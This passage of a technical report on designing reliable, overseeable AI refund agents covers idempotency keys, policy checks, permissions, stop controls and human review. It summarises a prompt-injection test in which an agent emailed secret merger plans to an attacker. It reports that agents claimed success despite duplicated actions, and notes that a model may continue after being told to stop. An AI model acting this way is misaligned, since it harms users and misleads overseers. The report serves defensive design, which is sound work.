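If the server crashes slightly earlier, after the payment service has sent the £40 but before the orchestration layer has saved the confirmation, the log ends with the model's tool call. On replay, the code reaches the payment, finds no result and pays again. The order record doesn't show the first refund either, so the policy check passes and the customer receives £80 in refunds for a £40 kettle.

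Temporal's *Error handling* describes this gap, in which Temporal retries a completed activity because it has no record of the completion. Saving more often can't close the gap, because the payment happens in one system and is recorded in another.

An idempotency key closes it. This is a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request:

1. Before the first attempt, the orchestration layer creates a key, such as "case 8812, refund 1", and saves it.
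2. It sends the key with the refund request. The payment service pays £40 and stores the outcome under the key.
3. After the crash, the replayed code sends the same request with the same key.
4. The payment service finds the key, pays nothing and returns the original confirmation.

The key must be identical on every attempt. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* calls this the most important detail, and warns against generating keys from the time or a random identifier at the moment of the retry. AWS suggests computing the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the content of the request. That works if the retry reuses a saved request, but it is risky if the model writes the request again, because changing the reason from "cracked kettle" to "kettle arrived cracked" would change the key. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored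 an agent to a point before a bank transfer ten times, and it made a duplicate transfer every time.

It is safer to build the key from values the model doesn't write, such as the case number and the item. A key based on the order number alone would block a legitimate refund if a second item from the same order turned out to be broken.

An agent could instead check whether the payment went through before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works with nine models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li introduced faults into most of the 25,930 runs and counted the actions the services had actually carried out.

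When a request had succeeded but the agent got a timeout, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the original request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56%. The agent checked, found nothing and tried again, and then both requests went through. Li proves that no policy based only on checking can reliably avoid this unless the maximum transit time is known. With delays of up to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs.

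Giving an agent a way to check its actions can lead to more duplicates. The duplicate rate was 13% for actions the agent could not check and 28% to 31% for actions it could, because the stronger models usually asked a human operator when they had no way to check.

Keys worked much better. When Li made the services accept a key for every action that was unsafe to repeat, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with faults, without extra software to enforce it. Among delayed requests, 432 retries reused the original key and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry, so the orchestration layer should attach the keys itself.

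In Li's runs without keys, the share that completed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when Li added software that resent failed requests up to three times, as many programs do by default. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The retailer can't rely on the agent's closing message to reveal a double refund, and should compare its own records with the payment service's every day.

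The faults were deliberate, so these figures don't measure how often real payments are duplicated. The runs without a fault produced no duplicates.

### Undoing a completed step

When a step fails after an earlier one has succeeded, the orchestration layer can run a compensating action to offset the completed step. Suppose the retailer lets its agent send replacements. To do so, the agent must reserve a kettle, book a courier and tell the customer. If no courier is available, the orchestration layer releases the kettle for sale. In this pattern, called a saga, each step has its own compensating action, and after a failure the software runs those for the completed steps in reverse order. A compensating action can fail too, so it needs its own retries and idempotency key.

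Compensation rarely restores the original situation. If the retailer pays a refund twice, it can ask the payment service to reverse the second payment or ask the customer to return the money, but either request may fail. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged.

Some actions have no compensating action. Nobody can unsend an email, take back a customer's address once a stranger has read it, or recover a deleted photograph that has no backup. The architect can put such steps after the other steps that might fail.

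Another option is to start with a step that is easy to reverse. In a payment example from Temporal, the program first blocks the amount in the customer's account and releases it if the transfer fails. The retailer could similarly hold each refund for an hour before sending the money, so that it could cancel a mistaken one at no cost, but every honest customer would wait an hour longer.

### A retry may follow a different plan

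Replay reuses the model's recorded outputs from a past run instead of calling the model again. A team could replay the kettle case 1,000 times and get a £40 refund each time. This is a useful test of the orchestration code, but only fresh runs can measure how reliably the agent makes that decision.

Replay also preserves the model's mistakes. If a badly formed reply caused the crash, replay may well crash at the same point until someone discards that reply.

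If the orchestration layer retries only the payment step, it reuses the saved tool call, which already specifies the amount and the order. If it restarts the whole case without the log, the model chooses again. In Li's tests, pairs of runs that faced the same situation took the same first action after a timeout only 82% of the time.

An idempotency key may not help after a restart. If the first run refunds £40 and the second orders a replacement kettle, the two actions have different keys, so the customer gets both. Keeping the log prevents this, as does a rule that counts refunds, replacements and vouchers against a single limit for each order.

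Sometimes the team wants a different plan. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent to an earlier point in its run. The system restores the earlier model replies from a log and adds notes on what didn't work, and the agent then continues in a new direction. This suits coding in an isolated workspace, where software can also restore the files, but it is less suitable for refunds because rewinding the agent doesn't reverse the payment.

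### Stopping bad runs and bad releases

None of these recovery methods can detect whether a refund is wrong. The following controls limit how long a fault continues or how many customers it affects.

| Control | Possible setting for the refund agent | What it limits | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 30 seconds per tool call | Delay from a slow service | A payment that goes through after the timeout |
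| Step budget | Ten model calls per request | Loops and wandering runs | A wrong refund on the second call |
| Spending budget | 20p of model use per request, and a daily cap on refunds | Computing costs and total losses | Wrong refunds below the cap |
| Circuit breaker | Pause payments when half of them fail within a minute | Repeated calls to a failing service | Wrong refunds that go through normally |
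| Simpler fallback | Fixed workflow or staff queue | Loss of service | Slower or less flexible decisions |
| Fixed model version | No change until the new version passes the tests | Variation from model updates | Random draws, rounding, new kinds of request |
| Gradual release with rollback | 1% of requests, then 10%, then all | The number of customers a bad version affects | Harm done before the rollback |

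Whether and when to retry depends on the fault. Temporal recommends retrying soon after a brief network fault, waiting longer when a service is limiting requests, and not retrying an error that can't resolve itself, such as an invalid email address. Retries can also multiply across layers. If the payment software, the orchestration layer and the model each make up to three attempts, one refund could lead to 27 payment requests, and the step budget would count only the model's attempts.

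AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends checking budgets before each call, because an alert afterwards comes once the money is spent. At 20p per request, the retailer's daily model bill couldn't exceed £2,000. But a strict budget can stop legitimate work. A Microsoft spending control blocks all further calls on a halted run until an operator resumes it. Microsoft treats halting as a last resort because stopping a legitimate run is itself an outage.

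A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing, then tries it again at intervals. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives example thresholds of 50% errors within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, with a new attempt every 30 seconds. A circuit breaker protects the payment service, but it would not have stopped the payments for the 400 undamaged kettles, because they all succeeded.

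A breaker based on business results might have caught those refunds, which averaged about 44 a day over nine days. If the retailer normally refunds five kettles a day, a rule that pauses automatic refunds on any product after 20 in one day would have cut the loss from £16,000 to roughly £800. The rule would also delay refunds to honest customers whenever the retailer sold a faulty batch, so staff would need to review each pause quickly.

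Fallbacks need enough capacity to be useful. If the model becomes unavailable and all 10,000 daily requests go to staff at five minutes each, they create more than 800 hours of work a day. The fixed workflow described earlier could handle the simple refunds and queue the rest. AWS also suggests switching to another model, but this brings back the variation that fixing the model version was meant to remove, so the team has to test the substitute as well. AWS advises telling users when a fallback lowers the quality of the service.

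Teams need to version more than the model. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* includes instructions, tool permissions and decision limits, and says a team should be able to return to any earlier version within minutes. That is possible only if the provider still offers the model that version used.

A gradual release is better at limiting harm than at detecting it. At 1% of traffic, or 100 requests a day, a version that gives a wrong refund an average of once in 100 requests would have a 37% chance of giving no wrong refunds on the first day. Any wrong refund it did give would look like any other refund until someone checked it.

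### The October 2026 reference architecture

With this many controls, the architect has to decide which part of the system owns each one. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general plan from which companies can derive their own designs. The paper collects 77 items from 11 sources, including research papers, guidance from AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud, and standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other. It merges items that serve the same purpose, leaving 44 capabilities, and assigns each to one of ten responsibilities. The right-hand column below applies this scheme to the refund agent.

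| Responsibility | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|
| L0: Business and solution design | The refund policy and the £100 threshold |
| L1: Client and experience | The form where customers write |
| L2: Access, identity and safety control | Establishing who is asking |
| L3: Agent and workflow orchestration | The loop, its saved state and its step budget |
| L4: Model access and inference | Calling the model and rejecting badly formed replies |
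| L5: Enterprise context and knowledge | The text of the returns policy |
| L6: Tool and action runtime | Checking and paying the refund |
| L7: Async and event infrastructure | A queue for cases that take days |
| L8: Platform and delivery infrastructure | Servers and the release system |
| L9: Evaluation, observability and improvement | Tests, and traces joined across components |

These are areas of ownership, so a request needn't pass through them in order, and one product can cover several. Four rules keep the boundaries clear:

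- Orchestration may request an action, but the tool runtime authorises it and carries it out.
- Saved state for one run stays separate from knowledge that later runs will use.
- Permission to enter the system doesn't include permission to use everything in it.
- Each component produces the evidence of what it did, and L9 only connects and analyses it.

Under this scheme, a saga belongs to two owners. Orchestration coordinates the recovery, and the tool runtime performs the compensating actions.

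To test the plan, Yu and colleagues built an agent that calculates the carbon intensity of an investment portfolio and checks proposed trades against a fund's rules. The model chose the next step and wrote the answers, while ordinary code did everything else. The code checked that every number in an answer came from the request or a tool result, and sent back four drafts because they contained figures the model had worked out itself. The retailer could likewise take the refund amount from the order record rather than the model's reply.

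The team ran seven questions three times each. Each run involved 5 to 41 exchanges between components, depending on the question. They also tried to break the four rules, for example by forging a login and by having someone approve their own trade, and the system refused both. They claim only that the results were consistent with the rule about evidence, because the test system had no L9 component.

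They then compared their plan with an earlier architecture for agents and found a place for all 11 of its elements, though they had to split six between responsibilities. The match is weaker support than it sounds because two of the researchers, Qinghua Lu and Liming Zhu, had also worked on the earlier architecture.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests show only that the boundaries can be enforced, not that they are better than other ways of dividing the system. They didn't measure how the boundaries affect cost, speed or security, but separation does add overhead, since one portfolio question took 27 exchanges. The agent recorded approved trades without executing them, and neither it nor the earlier architecture used L7, which covers queues and reliable delivery. The evaluation therefore didn't test a crash during a payment, a repeated request or a compensating action. An architect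 can use the plan to decide who owns the idempotency key, but will have to test separately whether the key prevents a second refund.

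## Permissions, policy checks and human approval

An idempotency key can stop the retailer from paying a refund twice, but not from paying one it shouldn't pay at all. The easiest safeguard against that is an instruction to the agent, such as "never refund more than £100 without approval". The model will usually follow it. But the model predicts each token from all the text it is given, including the customer's message, so that message can lead it to break the rule.

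Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested how reliably such instructions prevent data leaks. They told an agent running GPT-4.1-mini not to leak data, then asked it to summarise a document with malicious orders hidden in it. In all five trials the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker, because the document described this as part of a compulsory audit. When software outside the model checked each action before it ran, the attack failed every time, and the agent could still send ordinary reports.

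Stronger models also break rules when nobody is attacking them. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an airline's written policy and 50 customer-service tasks. With no other safeguard, the model broke at least one rule in nine of the tasks.

A policy check uses ordinary code to decide whether the action goes ahead, regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions. The written rule is still worth keeping because it should reduce how many proposed actions the check has to block.

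### How the check decides

When the model proposes a £40 refund for the kettle, the check needs four kinds of facts:

- **Identity:** which agent is asking, and for which customer.
- **Action:** a refund, as opposed to a lookup or a reply.
- **Amount:** £40.
- **Context:** what the customer paid, when the order arrived and what the retailer has already refunded.

The policy check should take only the action and the amount from the model's tool call. It should take the identity from the login and the context from the retailer's records, because a check that relied on the model's account of the order would repeat the model's mistakes.

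The code applies its rules to these facts and returns "allow", "block" or "escalate", which sends the case to a person.

| Proposed refund | Relevant facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £40 for the kettle | The buyer is asking, six days after delivery, with no earlier refund | Allow |
| £400 for the kettle | The customer paid £40 | Block |
| £70 for the coffee grinder | The buyer's brother is asking, 41 days after delivery | Escalate |
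| £60 for a broken lamp | The retailer has already refunded £90 on the same order | Escalate |

When two rules conflict, the stricter one should apply. In Palumbo and colleagues' system, a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it, and a default applies if no rule matches. For payments, escalating is a sensible default. The check should also return the reason for a block, so that the model can correct the amount or explain the refusal instead of making the same call again.

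An escalated refund is safe only if the person who receives it decides well. For the same reason, *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) doesn't count a request for clarification as a prevented violation. Its check can block an action, allow it or ask for clarification, and only a block stops the action regardless of what the user does next.

The retailer's £100 threshold applies to the total refunded on an order. If it applied to each refund separately, the agent could refund a customer £540 for six £90 lamps without anyone approving it. This could happen even with an honest customer, who might report each broken lamp as she unpacks it. Under the cumulative limit, the first refund goes through, but the second goes to staff because it would bring the total to £180.

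A customer with 20 orders could still receive £100 on each, so the retailer needs a limit per customer, perhaps over 30 days, alongside the agent's daily cap. These totals have to stay correct when several cases run at once. If two runs both read "nothing refunded so far", each can approve £90, so the check must reserve the amount in the same database operation that approves it, and release the reservation if the payment fails.

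### Closing the other routes

Palumbo and colleagues can guarantee that their system enforces the rules only if every relevant action passes through the check and the facts supplied to it are accurate. If the refund agent also had a password for the payment service, it could pay without going through the check.

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to read the order in the current case, but not to search every customer's address. Its payment tool can send money to the original card without accepting a card number from the model. This is more reliable than a rule against wrong card numbers, because the model has no way to supply one.

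Each agent also needs its own identity. If the refund and voucher agents shared a login, the records wouldn't show which of them had changed an order, and withdrawing the login would stop both. Telukunta and colleagues recommend issuing a cryptographic identity to each agent and checking its permissions on every call. Permission may also need to be limited to a single session. In a medical system that Palumbo and colleagues tested, a supervisor's approval to query a drug database applied to only one session of one agent. Enforcing this limit cut unauthorised queries from 40 in 15 trials to none. The agents still answered every question correctly, but the runs took about 20% longer.

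A short-lived credential expires after minutes, so a stolen or forgotten one soon becomes useless. The strictest version covers a single action. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) gives four jobs to separate components: one proposes an action, another decides on it, a third issues a token for that action, and a fourth verifies the token before the system acts. The component that proposes a payment therefore can't authorise it. Goujon's guarantee assumes that every route has a verifier, that nobody has stolen the signing keys, and that the system carries out exactly the action it verified. The book is conceptual and reports no measurements.

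Short-lived tokens cause a problem when human approval is slow. If a manager approves a refund the next morning, the token will have expired and another run may already have paid the refund. The system should repeat the policy check at the moment of payment, with the manager's approval as one of the inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues also describe a way to avoid giving the agent a credential. The agent sends a request without one, and the monitor adds the credential after approving the request.

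A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code or change files without affecting anything outside it. It suits coding agents but does little for the refund agent, whose payments have to reach the real payment service. The refund agent doesn't need to run code, so the architect can leave out the code-execution tool.

Stop controls need several levels. Staff should be able to pause one case, switch off payments while the agent continues to answer questions, withdraw one agent's credentials, or halt every agent. The stop has to take effect in the software that carries out tool calls, because a model may continue after being told to stop. Stopping an agent won't recall payments already in transit, so staff also need a list of those.

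If a stop takes 30 minutes to take effect, the agent could pay out almost £21,000 in that time. This assumes that requests arrive evenly, at about 208 every half hour, and that the agent pays the maximum of £100 on each. Telukunta and colleagues recommend practising the controls every quarter and recording how long they take. They say that on platforms they have run, overrides and circuit breakers stayed useful only when people exercised them. Their evidence is experience rather than measurement, but a drill takes little effort and would reveal problems such as the only person with the right password being on holiday.

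### How well enforcement has worked in tests

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a rule format that several later studies use for comparison. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer (the trigger), if the recipient isn't a family member (the condition), the software asks the user to confirm (the response). Other responses are to stop the run, carry out a different action, or make the model reconsider.

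The researchers wrote 25 rules for a coding agent and gave it 750 risky requests. They report that the rules caught more than 90% of the dangerous programs the agent tried to run. The rules flagged 333 programs, but the researchers inspected them and judged 58 harmless, or about one in six. In a household-robot simulation, a dozen rules eliminated every hazardous action, but the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for a typical coding run.

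The team wrote the rules from the test's own list of risks, so these results cover only dangers that someone had already described. When a language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the rules instead, some were too narrow or too broad. The model saw a tenth of the coding cases, and its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest, but some protected only the files named in the examples. Another rule banned the robot from pouring any liquid, which would have prevented it from watering a plant.

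Rules that check only the proposed action also miss violations that depend on earlier steps. *VIGIL* (2026) tested four systems on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. Many of the rules concerned the order of events, such as validating a file before using it.

| System | Violating runs caught, out of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL, which checks formal rules against the whole run | 69 | 8 |
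| A language model that judges the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which permits only listed calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, which checks each action as it comes up | 34 | 12 |

Progent flagged so many harmless runs because it rejects any command its policy doesn't list, and a written policy rarely lists every safe one. VIGIL's developers chose these runs to test rules that depend on earlier actions, which favours their system. On two other benchmarks, where a single action usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec did almost as well as VIGIL.

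VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds per run. A language model took about 4 seconds to translate the written policy into formal rules, and the check itself took 0.27 seconds. A retailer whose refund policy rarely changes could translate it once, have a person correct the result, and reuse it.

Customer-service tests are closer to the retailer's situation, and in these tests the effect of enforcement on task success varies. Palumbo and colleagues tested three models on the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Every agent had the written policy in its prompt, and half the runs also had enforcement. On average, enforcement raised success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The median check took less than a millisecond, and average cost rose by less than 4%.

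Blocking an action can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small code checks can raise success by preventing a wrong database change that the agent could not recover from. The block gives the agent another chance while the records are still correct. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Palumbo and colleagues' three models, did slightly worse with enforcement in both domains, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the checks it measured on the same benchmark.

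He and colleagues report much larger gains from Soteria, which adds planning to enforcement:

1. The model writes a plan as a small program, with branches for the different results a tool might return.
2. A theorem prover checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If the proof fails, the model repairs the plan, up to eight times.
3. The agent begins work with the plan as a guide. Before each tool call, a monitor checks the rules again, because the agent may depart from the plan and some plans never pass the proof.
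4. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent looks in the plan for another permitted route.

The retail policy became 33 formal rules and the airline policy became 24. Each set took a few hours to write and check with a model's help. One airline rule requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which would stop an agent from making up a figure.

Agents using Soteria committed no violations across 207 tasks and four models. On the retail tasks, the four models committed a total of 71 violations without a safeguard and 52 with AgentSpec. AgentSpec also lowered the success rate slightly for three models and from 46.5% to 37.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. With Soteria, Opus completed 90.4% of the retail tasks without a violation, but each task cost $0.64 instead of $0.37.

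The result of zero violations is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor blocks actions using the same rules He et al. used to count violations. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The gain in success may partly reflect a weak starting point. In tests by Palumbo et al., the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88% of the retail tasks without enforcement. He et al. ran their models at a low reasoning setting, which may explain some of the difference.

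False blocks remain a problem when rules aren't tailored to the task. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an earlier study in which generic monitoring rules caught about 70% of successful attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, the retailer would wrongly interrupt almost 3,000 requests a day.

### Harm that the rules permit

Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy allows. The 400 refunds on undamaged kettles are an example. Each refund went to a real buyer, fell within 30 days of delivery and was for £40, so a perfect check would have approved all of them. The fault was in the policy, which allowed a customer's word as proof of damage.

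Some rules depend on what the customer says. Several airline rules in Palumbo and colleagues' test, for example, use the passenger's stated reason for cancelling. The code applies these rules correctly every time, but a passenger who knows which reasons the airline accepts can claim one of them.

A policy check also can't inspect what happens inside a tool. In one of VIGIL's failures, an agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between those two steps, but the monitor recorded only a single call to the script. A tool that looks up an order, decides on a refund and pays it in one call would similarly leave the policy check with little to examine. Splitting it into smaller tools would make the steps visible to the check.

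Omissions are easy to overlook because there is no action to block. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that her claim is invalid, it never calls the payment tool, so the refund check never runs. He et al. require some follow-up actions, such as reading a file back after writing it, and check when the task ends that they were done. The retailer could attach a similar rule to the tool that closes a case. If a buyer reported damage within 30 days and got neither a refund nor a replacement, the case would go to staff.

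A policy can also change when someone turns it into code. VIGIL raised one false alarm when an agent moved a single appointment, because a rule about bulk calendar changes had lost the word "bulk" in translation. If a translation dropped the word "not", the check would reliably enforce the opposite of the policy. The policy's owner should therefore review examples of what the code allows and blocks, which is easier for a head of customer service than reading formal logic.

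### How much people can review

People decide the cases that rules can't settle, and their time is limited. Suppose 8,000 of the retailer's 10,000 daily requests lead to a proposed refund and a careful review takes two minutes. Reviewing every proposed refund would take 267 hours a day, which requires 45 employees if each can spend six hours a day on reviews. Reviewing 20% would take 53 hours a day and require nine employees.

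Nine people may still be too few at busy times. Together they can decide 270 cases an hour, so if a faulty batch of kettles produces 400 cases in one hour, 130 will still be waiting at the end of it. The architect has to decide what happens to them. If the system pays automatically after a delay, it pays without human approval when the retailer most needs that check, but if it holds the cases until someone can review them, honest customers have to wait as well.

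A queue also pressures reviewers to spend less time on each case. At 30 seconds each, nine people could clear 1,080 cases an hour, and the team would look efficient in the statistics even if nobody had opened the photographs. Architects in the focus group run by van Heesch and colleagues called such cursory review "fly-by approval".

An approval screen can save time by showing the amount, the reason for escalation, the order history and the photograph. Telukunta and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the agent's intention, how far the case departs from normal, and a proposed remedy, with a link to the full record. The facts should come from the order system wherever possible, because a reviewer who reads only the model's summary can't spot a mistake in it.

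### Can human capacity match the agents' behaviour?

Telukunta and colleagues propose a general condition for adequate oversight:

*V*(human) × *G* ≥ *V*(agents)

*V* stands for variety, the number of different situations or responses. *G* is the gain from tools that help reviewers, for example by grouping similar cases. The idea comes from cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety: a controller needs enough different responses to handle the disturbances it faces. A heating system that can't cool a room can't correct for a hot day, however accurate its thermometer is.

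A large volume of claims can contain little variety. The 400 kettle claims used similar wording, so staff could have treated them as one problem if a tool had shown them side by side. If the claims had reached 20 reviewers one at a time, each reviewer would have seen 20 plausible requests and might not have noticed a pattern.

The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, and Telukunta and colleagues want any shortfall to block deployment. They also suggest using the condition to test whether a company meets its legal duty of human oversight. The company can satisfy the condition either by giving reviewers better tools or by reducing what the agents can do. For example, if the refund agent can't choose the card that receives the money, reviewers don't have to watch for wrong cards.

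The condition is a useful reminder of this trade-off, but nobody could apply it as a measurement in its present form. The paper doesn't give units for variety or a procedure for calculating *G*. Without a rule for deciding when two situations count as different, a company could make the condition appear either met or unmet. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate precisely in production, and suggest approximating it from operating data.

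They also express the condition using entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

*H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*O*)

Here *H*(*A*) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, *H*(*O*) is the entropy of the oversight system, and *H*(*A*|*O*) is the uncertainty about the agents that remains once the oversight system's response is known. This version of the inequality always holds, because the right-hand side is the mutual information between *A* and *O*, which is never greater than *H*(*O*). It holds even for a manager who approves everything without looking, since both sides are then zero.

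The retailer can instead measure things like how long cases wait in the busiest hour, how many known errors reviewers catch, and how quickly they can stop payments. Any of these measurements can reveal inadequate oversight, but even together they don't rule it out.

Telukunta and colleagues also propose linking an agent's autonomy to its recent errors. If the target is 99.5% correct decisions, an agent that handles 8,000 refunds a day can make 40 mistakes. As the agent uses up that allowance, the system sends more decisions to people. The retailer might lower its approval threshold from £100 to £50. This is sensible if reviewers have time to spare, but it increases their workload just when the agent is performing worst. The retailer would need reserve staff, or a rule that pauses some refunds until the queue is shorter.

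### What people do when agents ask

Anthropic's study of how people supervise agents found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. The study also covers nearly a million tool calls that other companies' software made through Anthropic's service. About 80% of these calls appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible.

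People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may also take on harder tasks. People therefore supervised less on the tasks where a mistake is probably harder to spot. Claude itself classified the calls, and it sometimes recorded a person as involved when nobody was, so the true figures are probably lower.

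People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude Code also stopped on its own more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of those stops and asked for approval in only 11%. Much of what people contributed was therefore information the agent lacked, which a reviewer can't provide through an approval screen with only "yes" and "no" buttons.

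Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure alone can't show that people click without thinking, though it is often used as evidence that they do. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share. Judging how well people review requests requires knowing how many of the harmful ones they approve.

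Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it sells the agent in question. In August 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, similarly argued that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software makes most of these decisions, but points out that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of the cases Anthropic reported.

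These findings may not apply to refunds. A programmer who watches an agent change her own code understands the task, can run tests and can usually undo the change. A refund reviewer handles one stranger's case after another, and her approval releases the money. The usage data also don't show whether people interrupted the right actions. Experienced users could be interrupting more often because they have better judgement or because their tasks are harder.

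The retailer could test whether its reviewers rely too much on the agent by mixing 100 refund requests that it knows to be wrong into the normal queue, with payment disabled for those requests. Half would appear with the agent's recommendation to pay and half without it. If reviewers caught 45 of the 50 without a recommendation but only 30 of the 50 with one, the recommendation would be causing reviewers to miss errors. The retailer could then ask reviewers to record their own decision before seeing the recommendation, and repeat the test to see whether that helps.

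### Approving, sampling or responding to alerts

The retailer can have staff approve every refund, review a random sample, or step in when an alert flags a suspicious case. To compare these options, suppose 80 of the 8,000 daily refunds are wrong and reviewers recognise 70% of the wrong ones they see. Suppose also that alerts flag a fifth of all refunds, including 60% of the wrong ones.

| Method | Staff hours per day | Wrong refunds caught | Hours per wrong refund caught |
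|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every refund | 267 | 56 | 4.8 |
| Review a random 20% | 53 | 11 | 4.8 |
| Review the 20% that alerts select | 53 | 34 | 1.6 |

If staff cost £15 an hour, catching a mistaken refund of perhaps £40 costs about £71 with either of the first two methods and about £24 with alerts. Approving everything may be even worse than the table suggests, because reviewers would see 99 correct refunds for every wrong one and could easily stop paying attention. If they recognised only 30% of the wrong refunds, each catch would take 11 hours.

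Human approval is more worthwhile when a mistake is expensive or hard to reverse. At 4.8 hours of work per mistake caught, having a person check every £4,000 refund is good value. Approval can also stop a mistaken payment before it is made, whereas a review the next day can only start an attempt to recover the money. The head of customer service might reasonably accept some losses on routine £40 refunds that she would never accept on large ones.

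Alerts only work if someone has thought of the right warning signs. An alert for many refunds on one product would pick out the kettles, but not a new trick spread across 400 products. Random review is inefficient at catching individual mistakes, but it can reveal problems that no alert covers. In this example, 32 wrong refunds a day remain among the 6,400 that the alerts don't flag. Reviewing 100 of these unflagged refunds at random each day would take a little over three hours and turn up about ten mistakes a month. If several of the mistakes had something in common, the architect could write a new alert for it.

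A combination of three checks looks best for this retailer. Staff would approve refunds above £100 before payment, alerts would hold suspicious smaller ones, and staff would check a small random sample of the rest after payment. The retailer should count the alerts during a trial before deciding how many reviewers it needs. If the alerts select 40% of refunds instead of 20%, the nine reviewers will have 107 hours of work a day and only 54 hours to do it.

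## Reconstructing a failure from records

Random checks on paid refunds should turn up about ten mistakes a month, and the architect needs to find out how each one happened. One is a £40 refund for a kettle. The customer wrote that it had arrived cracked and attached a photograph, and the retailer paid within a minute. Two weeks later the kettle came back to the warehouse undamaged. The refund agent had seen only a one-line summary, "cracked kettle", which another agent had written from the blurred photograph, as in the earlier example of an error passed between agents.

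Running the case again might produce a different answer, so the investigation depends on what the system recorded at the time.

### What the trace has to contain

| Record | For the kettle refund | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact version behind each agent | Whether an update changed the behaviour |
| Instructions | The full text each agent received | Whether an agent departed from its instructions or the instructions were wrong |
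| Retrieved data | The order and the returns policy as they stood that day | Whether the agent misread the facts or had the wrong ones |
| Tool calls, results and messages between agents | The photograph, the summary, the order lookup, the payment | Where the error entered |
| Policy decisions | The version of the rules, the facts they used, the result "allow" | Whether the check failed or had no rule for this case |
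| Approvals | "Not required", because £40 is below £100 | Whether a person could have stopped the payment, and what that person saw |
| Identities | The customer's login and each agent's own credentials | Who acted, and for whom |

The trace needs copies of the data rather than links, because the linked records can change. Someone who followed a link to the order today would find the refund already on it, which the agent couldn't have seen. The approval entry should also be explicit, because a blank would leave it unclear whether the refund needed no approval or the system had failed to record one.

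Each component should also record its own actions, as Yu and colleagues' reference architecture requires. The payment service's record is good evidence that £40 left the account. The agent's closing message is much weaker evidence, since agents in Li's tests usually reported success even when they had carried out an action twice.

### What decision records add

The trace can't explain why the refund agent received a summary instead of the photograph. Someone chose that design months earlier, and the reasons belong in an architecture decision record, a short dated note about one design choice. The software engineer Michael Nygard popularised the format in a 2011 blog post, with headings for the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. For an agent, it is worth adding who accepted the risks and how much loss they expected. The retailer's record might look like this:

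| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The photograph agent sends the refund agent one line of text |
| Reason | Sending the image to both agents would raise the cost of each request |
| Alternative rejected | Staff look at every photograph |
| Accepted risk | Some summaries of unclear photographs will be wrong, at a cost of up to £500 a month |
| Design chosen by | The architect |
| Risk accepted by | The head of customer service |
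| Review | After three months, or sooner if losses pass £500 in a month |

The date matters because people explain their choices differently once they know what went wrong. If the team keeps these records alongside the code, the version history shows whether anyone edited them after the failure. If nobody wrote anything about unclear photographs, probably nobody considered them, and the architect should have to explain that.

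A decision record is only its author's account. An architect might list cost as the reason when the real reason was a deadline, or leave out a risk that would have delayed approval.

### Which step, which design choice and whose decision

An investigation of the kettle refund has to establish which step caused the failure, which design choice allowed it, and which person or body was responsible for that choice.

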